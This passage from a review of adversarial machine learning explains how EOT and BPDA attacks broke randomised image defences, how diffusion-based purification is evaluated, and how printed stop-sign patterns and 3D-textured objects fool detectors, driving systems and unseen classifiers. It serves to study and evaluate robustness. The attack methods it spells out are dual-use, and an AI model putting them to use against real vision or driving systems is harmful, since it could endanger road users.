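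EOT alone defeated random resizing and padding. It reduced InceptionV3's accuracy to 0.0%, and every attack produced its randomly chosen target label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner let each colour value change by up to about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, less than the 10 that Xie and colleagues had allowed in their strongest test, and counted an attack as successful only if the defended classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. An image that fools the classifier on 90% of random draws would meet this standard only about 35% of the time.

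Guo and colleagues' defences needed a second technique as well, because some of their steps have no usable gradient. When a program reduces colours to 3 bits, for example, it rounds each value to one of eight levels. Raising a value from 0.60 to 0.62 leaves the rounded result at 0.571, so the gradient is zero even though a larger change would matter. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's solution, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence $g$ on the way forward but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. A cleaned picture looks much like the original, so the simplest approximation is to pretend that $g$ changes nothing:

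$$\nabla_x \log P(y \mid g(x)) \approx \nabla_z \log P(y \mid z)\,\big|_{z = g(x)}$$

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used expectation over transformation (EOT) against cropping, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against colour reduction and JPEG compression, and both together against total variance minimisation and quilting. The combined attack applies the random transformation to the image several times, approximates the gradient each time, and averages the gradients.

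The third defence that relied on randomness, stochastic activation pruning, switches off some of the network's internal units at random. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke it by averaging ten gradients at each step of their attack and correcting a division by numbers close to zero that had made the gradients explode.

The table covers all nine defences. Some were for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small colour photographs in ten categories, and one was for handwritten digits. A dash means Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's main text gives no comparable earlier figure.

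| Defence | Obstacle to ordinary attacks | What they used | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | Randomness, missing gradients | EOT, BPDA or both | Over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | EOT and a numerical fix | – | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding (colours as strings of ones and zeros) | Missing gradients | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
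| PixelDefend (moves pictures towards likely ones) | Very long computation | BPDA | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (the same idea, for digits) | Very long computation | BPDA | – | 55% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Misleading gradients | High-confidence examples | – | 5% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | None | Ordinary repeated attack | Claim upheld | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | Ordinary repeated attack | 16% | 15% |

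The "before" figures come from weaker tests, so the difference between the two columns is how much those tests overstated the defences. The earlier tests of Guo and colleagues' defences also used an attacker who did not know about the transformation, whereas the later attacker did. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner add that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full details of the process.

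The zero scores are also for each defence on its own. Xie and colleagues' competition entry combined randomisation with adversarial training, but the main text gives no result for that combination. It does give a result for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training. Adding adversarial training had raised the encoding's claimed accuracy to 80%, but under the new attack the combination scored 30%, less than the 47% for adversarial training alone.

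### When randomness can still help

In the final version of the turtle paper, Athalye and colleagues write that defences based on randomly transforming the input "are not secure". This is well supported for the published defences, but it does not follow that every random transformation is useless. They give the example of replacing every pixel with a random value, which EOT cannot overcome. This would be a perfect defence against targeted attacks, but it would also make the classifier useless because it destroys the picture along with the perturbation.

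Practical cases lie between this extreme and a 10% change of size. Wider distributions of transformations usually require larger perturbations, so a defence could in principle be random enough that no perturbation within a given limit succeeds. But that much randomness would also lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, which is why Xie and colleagues kept their range of sizes small.

Randomized smoothing uses the trade-off openly. As *Faults That Fortify* (2026) explains, it averages a network's predictions over copies of a picture with added random noise and obtains a probabilistic guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the noisy copies receive the same label, where $p$ is above one half, the majority label cannot change under any perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

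$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee does not depend on hiding a gradient, so a better attack cannot break it. It is probabilistic only because the defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample.

The guarantee also covers only very small changes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a colour scale from 0 to 1 and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 0.58. Spread evenly over the 268,203 colour values of an InceptionV3 picture, that is less than a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with the 8 steps that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used.

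A weaker argument for randomness is that it increases the computation an attack needs. An attack that averages 40 draws needs 40 times as many passes through the network per step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject this as a form of protection, writing that a defence that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. *MOAT* (2026), which proposes random resizing against attacks designed to make an image model waste computation, still counts the computation required for EOT among the obstacles to an informed attacker. It relies on randomness and steps that are hard to differentiate, the same two properties that Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017.

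### Testing defences built on diffusion models

Averaging over the defence's randomness has since become a routine part of testing. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls EOT the standard evaluation for defences with random gradients. *NADD* (January 2026) uses EOT correctly, with 20 samples, although it wrongly expands the abbreviation as "Expectation Over Time".

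DiffPure, a defence from 2022, uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds random noise to an input and has the model remove it, in the hope that the perturbation disappears with the noise. This extends the reasoning behind random resizing, and it combines randomness with a very long computation, two of the obstacles that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists the difficulties of attacking such defences as vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory needed to compute them, and a large amount of randomness.

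DiffPure's developers reported an accuracy of 70.64% under attack on CIFAR-10, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* notes that later tests found such gains overestimated. Part of the problem was that most designers of such defences took BPDA to be the strongest informed attack, according to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), although it avoids computing the defence's real gradient. BPDA can make a defence look more robust than it is. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) gives DiffPure 81.45% on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT, well above its developers' own figure. The averaging in EOT reduces noise in the approximate gradient but does not correct the error in the approximation itself.

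More demanding tests compute the full gradient. *ADBM* (2024) does so by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all, and combines this with many EOT samples and many steps. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a first attack on a diffusion-based defence failed to produce useful gradients and left accuracy at 69%. A second attack, with gradients through the whole defence, reduced accuracy to an average of 28.1% over steps 50 to 100, with a minimum of 21.9%. The average is the fairer figure, because the lowest of many fluctuating readings partly reflects luck. The defence's randomness may also have caused some of the errors, since it can make the classifier get pictures wrong that it would otherwise get right. The second attack took two days on two A100 processors, so the computing power required limits who can test these defences properly.

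The amount of noise presents DiffPure with the same trade-off as the simpler defences. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports its accuracy at three noise levels:

| Noise level | Ordinary pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

The lowest noise level leaves some of the adversarial perturbation in place, while the highest also removes part of what identifies the object, so accuracy falls on both clean and adversarial images.

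A test that uses EOT can still be inconclusive. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) introduces a randomised network that labels 86.81% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 81.81% under an attack that uses no gradients. Its gradient attack runs for up to 100 steps and averages five random draws at each step. Accuracy kept falling as the number of steps rose, which the paper takes as a sign that the gradients are informative, but it could equally mean that a longer attack would do more damage. Five draws may also be too few, since in *DRIFT*'s tests of another randomised defence, going from 5 draws to 20 made the attack noticeably stronger.

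### Attackers who can only send queries

Random transformations are easier to justify as a defence against an attacker who cannot see inside the network and can only query it. This attacker can still use EOT by submitting the same picture several times and averaging the scores, but that takes more queries, which the owner of a service can count or limit.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tests such an attack on CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 queries per picture when the attacker averages ten answers at each step. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one older randomised defence and about 70% against two others. The paper's own defence, which randomly rescales the network's output scores, still lowered the success rate by about 45% or more.

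Averaging also cannot remove an error that is the same every time. In the one-pixel example, the true average gradient was 1. If a defence shifts every answer so that the gradient appears 3 lower, the attacker's average settles at −2 however many draws it includes, and the pixel moves the wrong way. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses this difference between random and constant errors to explain why its defence withstood EOT. An attacker might learn a constant shift and subtract it, so the paper also tested an attack that repeatedly estimates and exploits a defence's pattern. The defence was more robust than random logit scaling when judged by the more successful of the two attacks, though the paper cautions that its evidence does not prove the shift was the cause.

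## Stop signs, object detectors and driving systems

When MIT CSAIL publicised the turtle, it wrote that the same method could produce a bomb that a network would classify as a tomato, and might even make an object invisible to the network. It asked readers to imagine a terrorist altering a bomb so that an airport security device would miss it, but said such a scenario was years away.

It also reported labsix's own cautions that the group had no evidence anyone was doing this, that 3D printing was slow and expensive, and that airport security uses X-rays. The last point matters because an X-ray image depends mostly on an object's material and thickness, whereas the turtle fools the classifier only through its surface colours.

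The photographs showed that one known classifier usually gave one printed object the wrong label an attacker had chosen. A driving system contains much more than a classifier. Typically, a tracker links an object detector's results from frame to frame, so the system does not lose an object that the detector misses once. A planner then decides what the vehicle should do, and a controller works the brakes and steering. To make a car run a stop sign, an attacker has to fool the detector often enough, and at the right distances, to change the planner's decision. Most research on this question has used stop signs because they are flat, easy to print and important to safety.

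### Signs that fooled a classifier but not a detector

In 2017, a team that included Ivan Evtimov of the University of Washington and Kevin Eykholt of the University of Michigan made stop signs that traffic-sign classifiers got wrong. Athalye and colleagues compared their own attack with this one, which was optimised over photographs taken by hand. Some of the signs were posters that looked like faded stop signs, and others were real signs with stickers. The team photographed the signs from various positions and from a moving car, cropped each picture to the sign, shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels and gave it to a classifier.

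In October 2017, Lu and colleagues in the Illinois group ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other team's pictures and videos. They found that both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They gave no detection rates because they thought the effect was too strong to need statistics.

They blamed the cropping. Cutting a picture exactly to the edges of a sign and resizing it puts the sign in the same place and at the same size in every image given to the classifier. This removes most of the effect of distance, which was the effect in dispute. A detector has to locate the sign itself, and its boxes are rarely exact. A box is usually scored by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. A common pass mark is one half, which is the score of a box that is the right size but a third of its width too far to one side. The part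 of the detector that assigns labels must therefore handle signs that are well off-centre, and a perturbation has to work in all those positions too.

Lu and colleagues also pointed to the low resolution of the cropped pictures. An attacker has fewer pixels to overcome in a 32-by-32 crop than in the region of at least 64 by 64 pixels that YOLO uses for each prediction. YOLO can also use the surroundings of a sign, which the crop removes.

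They also raised a more theoretical doubt. A pattern that fools a network over a range of distances and two viewing angles implies a three-dimensional family of wrongly labelled images, all close to images that the network labels correctly. They questioned why a network's errors would line up so neatly with changes of viewpoint, and thought it simpler to suppose that the cropping had removed those changes. Later the same month, the turtle weakened this argument as it applied to classifiers. The errors do not have to be arranged in any special way if an optimiser can search for a texture whose views all fall among them.

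The October paper claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. The claim was correct when the paper was written.

### One sign and 1,805 boxes

YOLO v2, the version that researchers attacked most in 2018, divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in total. For each box, it estimates the position and size, the probability that the box contains an object, and the probabilities of 80 labels. It then discards boxes with low scores and merges those that overlap heavily.

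To make a sign disappear, the attacker must lower the score for "stop sign" in every box at once. If one box stays above the threshold, the detector still reports the sign. In Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, the attack therefore targets the highest of these scores. Leaving out the terms that keep the pattern smooth and printable, the objective is

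$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\max_{b} \, P_b(\text{stop sign} \mid t(x'))\Big]$$

where $b$ runs over all the boxes and $t$ is a random change of view, as in EOT. As the car moves, the sign passes from one grid cell to the next, and the largest score moves with it. A pattern that suppresses the score in one cell has to do the same in the others.

Faster R-CNN uses one network to propose regions that may contain an object and a second to label each region. Several regions of different shapes can cover the same sign, and the attack has to make the second network mislabel all of them.

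### Signs that fooled detectors

Two months after the October paper, three of its four authors built the kind of sign they had said did not yet exist. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry filmed 22 approaches to real stop signs and took five frames from each. They marked the sign's corners by hand in every frame so that they could paste one pattern into all the frames in the correct perspective. They then used 12 of the videos to adjust the pattern so that it lowered Faster R-CNN's average score for "stop sign", and kept the others for checking and testing.

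A tiny change was enough to fool the detector in a single image, but a pattern that worked across many views had to be large and obvious, even when the researchers added a penalty for departing from a normal sign. The three patterns they chose worked very well in digital form, where Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in only 1 of 110, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40 frames. When printed and stuck to a real sign, the two milder patterns were largely ineffective. The third and most extreme pattern did better, but its success depended on distance. The table totals their counts for that sign across light and dark versions and two backgrounds.

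| Distance | Altered sign detected | Ordinary sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 14 of 89 frames (16%) | 48 of 85 (56%) |
| Medium | 8 of 51 (16%) | 40 of 51 (78%) |
| Near | 56 of 69 (81%) | 63 of 69 (91%) |

The altered sign was 30 inches across and the ordinary one 20 inches, so the comparison probably understates the attack's effect. Even so, the detector usually recognized the altered sign once the car came close. At close range, Faster R-CNN found it in 48 of 51 frames against the sky but only 8 of 18 against trees, where it stood out less. In July, the group had expected attacks to fail at long range and work nearby, but their own successful sign worked at long range and usually failed nearby.

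The same paper contains a small test of the input-cleaning defences that Guo and colleagues had proposed. Shrinking a picture and enlarging it again restored the detection in all ten pictures with perturbations made for a single view. It restored very few detections when the perturbations were made for many views. In one case, detections rose from 1 to 8 of 110 frames. Lu and colleagues suggest that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, while large ones work as patterns that the network recognises. This hypothesis is consistent with the failure of such defences against EOT.

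They also accepted that the turtle was persistently misclassified from different angles, but "at a roughly fixed distance", and noted that its perturbation was visible. The point about distance is accurate for the optimisation, which varied it by only about 20%. By comparison, a stop sign appears eight times as wide to a car's camera at 5 metres as it does at 40.

Eykholt and colleagues also objected that it was unclear how many kinds of transformation the turtle could withstand. That is a little unfair, since Athalye and colleagues list their ranges, but these are much narrower than driving requires. Eykholt's team continued to use real photographs and added simulated changes of size, position and perspective. They made a poster that covers a whole stop sign and a set of stickers that covers part of one, and filmed both at distances of up to 30 feet. The table gives the share of video frames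 in which the detector failed to recognise the sign.

| Attack and detector | Laboratory | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85% | 63.5% |
| Poster made for YOLO v2, Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The poster worked as well indoors on a detector of a different design as on the original detector, but outdoors it lost nearly half its effect when transferred. A laboratory result is therefore a poor guide to what a pattern will do on a road, particularly against an unfamiliar detector.

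### EOT applied to Faster R-CNN

*ShapeShifter* is the closest of these attacks to the turtle and takes EOT directly from the earlier work. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) pasted the altered sign into random background photographs at random positions, angles and sizes, and averaged the attack's loss over the regions that Faster R-CNN proposed. Selecting those regions has no usable gradient, so they held the regions fixed within each step and selected them again at the next.

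Chen and colleagues first measured similarity to a real sign by the distance between pixel values, but found that robust patterns then made the sign hard for people to recognise. So they changed only the red area and left the white letters alone. The resulting signs still read "STOP", but the changes are plain to see, and one sign appears to have a ball painted on it. They call these perturbations overt, and expect that a person would notice them but still read the sign correctly.

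They printed three such signs, one meant to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball, and one as anything other than a stop sign. They photographed each indoors from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60°. They then put each beside a real stop sign in a car park and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 mph, starting about 200 feet away.

| Intended label | Indoors: intended label | Indoors: not "stop sign" | Driving: intended label | Driving: "stop sign" |
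|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 87% | 93% | 190 of 405 frames | 1 frame |
| Sports ball | 40% | 93% | about 160 of 445 frames | none |
| Any wrong label | – | 73% | – | none of 367 frames |

Faster R-CNN detected the real sign beside the altered one in every frame. In most of the remaining frames, it detected nothing where the altered sign stood. The majority vote over frames that the Illinois group had proposed in July would not have identified the stop sign in any of these drives.

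The attack failed from 5 feet away at 60°, where the detector correctly recognised all three signs. Chen and colleagues explain that they had not simulated the distortion of a steep viewing angle, so this view lay outside the distribution. They also made fainter versions of the signs, and the fainter "person" sign received its intended label in only 13% of the indoor photographs.

The attack also transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues showed the indoor photographs to seven other detectors trained on the same dataset. Taken together, the seven still found a stop sign in 57% of the views of the "person" sign, 71% for the sports ball and 97% for the sign with no fixed target. The attack needed full access to the model, and a carmaker would not normally publish its detector. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a safety system is unlikely to use a general-purpose detector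 that looks for sports balls. ShapeShifter extends the turtle's method, but they left 3D-printed objects that fool detectors to later work.

### A bag over the sign

By mid-2018, researchers could print a sign that a known detector overlooked. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) questioned whether this mattered for security. Its co-authors included Ian Goodfellow, who had defended physical attacks to Quartz a year earlier.

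They object that an attacker who wants to cause a crash at a junction can put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down, all without knowing anything about machine learning. A sign lying on the ground fools every detector, known or unknown, in any light and from any angle, while EOT achieves this robustness only with effort and within limits. They argue that if an attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal, the research problem has probably left out something important about the real threat.

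Signs blow over in storms, some junctions lack a sign they should have, pedestrians wear shirts printed with road signs, and detectors miss some ordinary signs. Designers must therefore build self-driving cars that stay safe when they do not detect a stop sign, whether or not anyone is attacking them. Gilmer and colleagues add that making a detector robust to tiny perturbations would not clearly improve it if it then recognised fewer ordinary signs.

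For an attacker, an altered sign has some advantages over a missing one. A fallen sign affects every driver and is likely to be repaired, while human drivers will still obey a sign with odd stickers on it, so the danger falls on automated cars and may last longer. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can give an attacker deniability and more time, but they argue that it is rarely essential, since an attacker who cannot manage a subtle change can make an obvious one. For the stop sign, I find no good answer to this argument in the attack papers.

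ShapeShifter's own results support the reply, because only its conspicuous signs worked reliably.

Gilmer and colleagues describe attackers who face real constraints on appearance. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match must evade copy-detection software while keeping the match watchable. Someone on a list of banned people may try to get past a face-recognition camera while guards watch for masks and odd behaviour, so the disguise has to look like an ordinary face. Within these limits, both attackers can change a great deal. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a convincing case in which the change had to be undetectable and found none.

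The turtle fits this looser requirement fairly well. Its texture is visibly strange, but a person still sees a turtle. The bomb scenario fits badly, because a bomber needs the bomb to work but doesn't need guards to recognise it, and would do better to hide it in a bag than to print a special texture on it. The turtle is closer to the opposite case, a harmless-looking object that a camera misidentifies as a gun. Someone who wanted to trigger false alarms could carry such a toy past guards who would stop a replica rifle. The harm would be limited because anyone who checked the alarm would see a turtle.

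### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Researchers can test whether a fooled detector leads to a dangerous decision. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size copies of stop signs from three published attacks: RP2, by Eykholt's team, and the later SIB and FTE. They filmed the signs as a driver would see them at the roadside, from 45 metres away down to 4, and measured how often each of four detectors found them in each stretch of road.

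They then fed these rates into a driving simulator. At each moment, the program randomly kept or dropped the detection of the sign according to the measured rate for that distance. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller of the kind used in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. It approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

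The most successful attack hid the stop sign from its detector 71.2% of the time on average, but none of the attacks made the car run the sign. Hard braking from 30 mph takes about 15 metres, and between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the detectors under attack still found it in 90.4% of frames. The tracker therefore had a record of the sign before the car had to brake, and later misses made no difference. Eykholt's team had tested only up to 30 feet, or about 9 metres, which is shorter than the braking distance even at 25 mph.

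A tracker can make a high miss rate harmless. Suppose it discards a sign only after 40 missed frames in a row, one of the settings Wang and colleagues tried. If the detector has a 90% chance of missing each frame, independently of the others, the chance of missing a given run of 40 frames is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. If the tracker discards a sign after six missed frames, the equivalent chance is 53%. Real errors tend to come in runs, so a simulation that drops detections independently may make the simulated car safer than a real one.

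The zero violation rate also depends on the simulation settings. When the simulated car braked gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared instead of 6, one unmodified attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker and 50% with another. Gentle braking from 35 mph takes about 36 metres, and at that distance the attack hid the sign almost completely. An unmodified attack that hides pedestrians with a patterned T-shirt also did much better than the stop signs, causing collisions in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. The zero for Faster R-CNN is not very informative, because the SIB sign barely affected the copy of the detector that the researchers used. They did not test ShapeShifter, which had hidden a sign for nearly a whole drive.

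Wang and colleagues traced part of the original attacks' weakness to the distribution used in EOT. The designers had drawn the size of the sign in the picture evenly from some range. A car does not see sizes evenly. The apparent size $s$ of a sign of width $L$ at distance $D$, through a lens of focal length $f$, is

$$s = \frac{Lf}{D}$$

At constant speed, the car takes the same number of frames in every metre of road. Because $D = Lf/s$, a small change in $s$ corresponds to a stretch of road proportional to $1/s^2$, and the sizes therefore follow the distribution

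$$p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

As a car drives at constant speed from 40 metres to 5 metres away from a stop sign, the sign's apparent size doubles by 20 metres and reaches eight times its original value by the end. An attacker who samples sizes evenly therefore takes 86% of the samples from the last 15 metres, where the car captures only 43% of its frames and has little room left to brake.

They recomputed the attacks with the corrected distribution and restricted them to distances at which a detection could still affect the car. The table compares the results over the speeds at which the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign.

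| Attack and detector | Missed, all distances | Missed, critical distances | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2: original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| RP2, YOLO v2: redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3: original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v3: redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| FTE, YOLO v5: original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v5: redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

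The 10% figure required a further adjustment to the pattern. Overall miss rates rose moderately, but violations went from occurring in no runs to occurring in most. The average miss rate over all distances therefore predicts very little about what a car will do. The redesigned YOLO v5 attack caused violations in 80% of runs at 30 mph, yet its overall miss rate was lower than that of the original RP2 attack, which caused none at the speed used to test it.

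Each percentage comes from ten simulated runs, and the attacker knew the detector. The study shows that fooling a detector does not necessarily cause a crash, but it does not show that a full driving system will correct the detector's errors.

### Tests on production cars

An attacker in the street would normally face a commercial system whose workings are secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs, made without access to the system, consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving, and describes this as the first such demonstration.

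A broader test had a much lower success rate. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used four car models from 2023 and 2024 for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs. The researchers made signs with the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks, computing each attack against two public detectors and hoping it would transfer to the cars. This gave 30 combinations, and they tested each in three drives.

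The car displayed the correct sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and failed every time in the other two. The overall attack success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers. Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of the same car, and neither worked on its speed-limit function. FTE had fooled one unidentified commercial vehicle in its designers' own test, but it fooled none of these four.

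The researchers also found a feature they call spatial memorisation. They displayed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign, so they had stored its type and position until they passed it. An ordinary tracker drops an unseen object within about three seconds.

This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to register a sign, and let $f_j$ be the attack's chance of success in stretch $j$. To hide a sign, the attack has to succeed in all of them. To make a false sign appear, it needs to succeed only once:

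$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

With five stretches, the results are as follows.

| Success in each stretch | Sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 77% | over 99.9% |

When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to attacks on known detectors, RP2's success rate at hiding a stop sign fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. The formula treats the stretches as independent, which is doubtful because every combination in the car tests gave the same result all three times.

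The turtle was designed to be classified as a rifle, so it would cause a false detection rather than hide an object. If a system stored every rifle sighting, one mistaken frame would be enough. A majority vote across frames would require the mistake to persist, and the turtle's 82% success rate would usually be high enough. The decision rule therefore matters much less for the turtle than for attacks that hide objects, provided that the system's detector made the same error as the classifier.

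Memory cannot fully explain why the cars resisted the attacks. The one car that did not memorise signs withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the simpler explanation is that the patterns did not transfer to its detector. The car that the attacks fooled did memorise signs, so the attack must have hidden the sign throughout the approach.

The tests took place in sunshine on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph. Three failures in a row are compatible with an underlying success rate of up to about 56%, using the same Wilson formula as for the turtle's photographs. An attack counted as a success if the dashboard did not show the sign when it should have, whether or not the car stopped. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this assumes that every car of a given brand behaves like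 the one model they tested. The estimate also includes the sales of a fifth brand, which they did not test, to keep the identities of the four tested brands secret.

### Planners without a separate detector

Research in 2026 still treats the gap between fooling one component and affecting the whole vehicle as unresolved. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 simulation result and calls for physical hardware tests in which the car's response affects what its camera records next.

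Some newer driving software uses an end-to-end planner, a single trained system that turns camera images into a planned path. It may lack the separate tracker that protected the simulated cars in 2023. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests printed-style patches against such planners on NAVSIM, a research benchmark built from driving logs. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. On one log examined in detail, its collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, but the patches never sent it off the road or into the wrong lane. These errors are in planned paths rather than a real car's movements, but the patches can cause them without first hiding a particular object from the system.

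## Later textured objects: unknown classifiers and robots

For several years after the turtle, hardly anyone made another 3D-printed adversarial object. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists 46 main methods of attacking vision systems with physical things such as stickers, patches, clothing and projected light, and only the turtle's method used a 3D-printed object. Researchers therefore had little evidence about whether such an object could fool a model whose parameters the attacker had never seen, or disrupt a machine that acts on camera images.

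In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (December 2023), Huang, Dong and colleagues tested their method, TT3D, on classifiers that had not been used to make the adversarial objects. They wanted these classifiers to give an object the same chosen wrong label as the classifier it was made against, which is harder than causing just any error.

### Changing the numbers behind the colours

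TT3D starts with pictures of an object from several angles and does not need a ready-made 3D model. It fits a neural radiance field (NeRF) to them, a function that gives the colour and density at any point in space. The version that Huang and colleagues use stores lists of numbers, called features, on a three-dimensional grid. To find the colour at a point $p$, the program reads the features $f(p)$ from the grid and passes them through a small neural network $N$:

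$$c(p) = N(f(p))$$

A second grid and network give the density, from which a standard algorithm extracts a triangle mesh. The program then works out the colour at every corner of the mesh.

The turtle's attack adjusted the colours of individual texels. TT3D instead adjusts the features in the grid and the parameters of the small network, which changes the colours. Each feature or parameter can affect many points on the surface, which makes it harder to produce a pattern that fools only one classifier.

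Suppose three neighbouring points have features 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and each point's brightness is its feature multiplied by a shared weight $w$, which starts at 1. The classifier's gradient with respect to the three brightnesses is $(1, -1, 1)$. If an attacker changes the brightnesses directly with a step size of 0.1, they become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, a speckle that another network may not respond to. If the attacker can change only $w$, the gradient is $0.4 - 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.5$, and the same step size raises $w$ to 1.05. The brightnesses then become 0.42, 0.525 and 0.63, which still increase smoothly. The real grid allows much more detail but limits the attacker in a similar way.

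TT3D also moves the corners of the mesh slightly. The linear rendering formula used for the turtle cannot account for changes in shape, so Huang and colleagues use a renderer that supplies gradients for both shape and colour. Adding shape changes raised average success on unseen networks by about four to six percentage points. Shape changes alone hardly ever produced a chosen label if the object still had to look natural.

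The rest of the objective averages the attack's loss over random views, as in EOT, and adds penalties for visible differences, displaced corners and a rough surface. The program varies pose, distance and viewpoint in the 3D scene, and contrast and blur in the rendered picture.

### Eleven classifiers

Huang and colleagues made 100 objects from 30 ImageNet categories, chose the target labels at random and rendered each object from 100 random viewpoints. They designed one set of objects to fool the classifier ResNet-101 and tested the renderings on ten other ImageNet classifiers, including InceptionV3. For comparison, they ran a version of MeshAdv that changes the mesh's colours and corner positions directly, without limiting the colours. The table gives the share of renderings that received the target label.

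| What the attack changes to alter the colours | ResNet-101 (source) | Ten unseen networks, average | InceptionV3 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colours directly | 99.9% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Small network only | 56.9% | 33.0% | 27.8% |
| Grid only | 80.9% | 52.9% | 51.6% |
| Both (TT3D) | 89.0% | 65.4% | 55.1% |

The direct attack succeeded almost every time against the classifier used to create it but almost never against others, much as the attack on 21 fixed resizing patterns failed on random ones. Like the turtle's method, it changes the colours directly, but the turtle's texture also had a colour penalty and had to withstand large changes in lighting, which may have made its pattern coarser. The comparison suggests that other classifiers would seldom have labelled the turtle "rifle", but Huang and colleagues did not test the turtle.

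Success rates on unseen networks ranged from 51.5% to 89.1%. The highest, for DenseNet-121, should be treated with caution because it is slightly above the rate for the source model, and it falls to 73.0% when the attack does not change the shape. Without DenseNet-121, the average for TT3D is 62.8%. A second set of objects was made against DenseNet-121, which gave the target label to 96.7% of their renderings. The ten other networks did so for 51.1% on average.

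Although these networks were unseen, all eleven choose from the same 1,000 ImageNet labels, so the attacker knows that the target label exists and roughly which photographs were used to train the networks on it. A commercial service may use different labels and training data.

Huang and colleagues also rendered the objects in two other programs, MeshLab and Blender. On ResNet-101, success fell from 89.0% to 60.7% in MeshLab and to 83.9% in Blender. These figures do not support their claim that performance did not drop significantly. The MeshLab result shows that changing the renderer can greatly reduce success, even before the object is printed and photographed.

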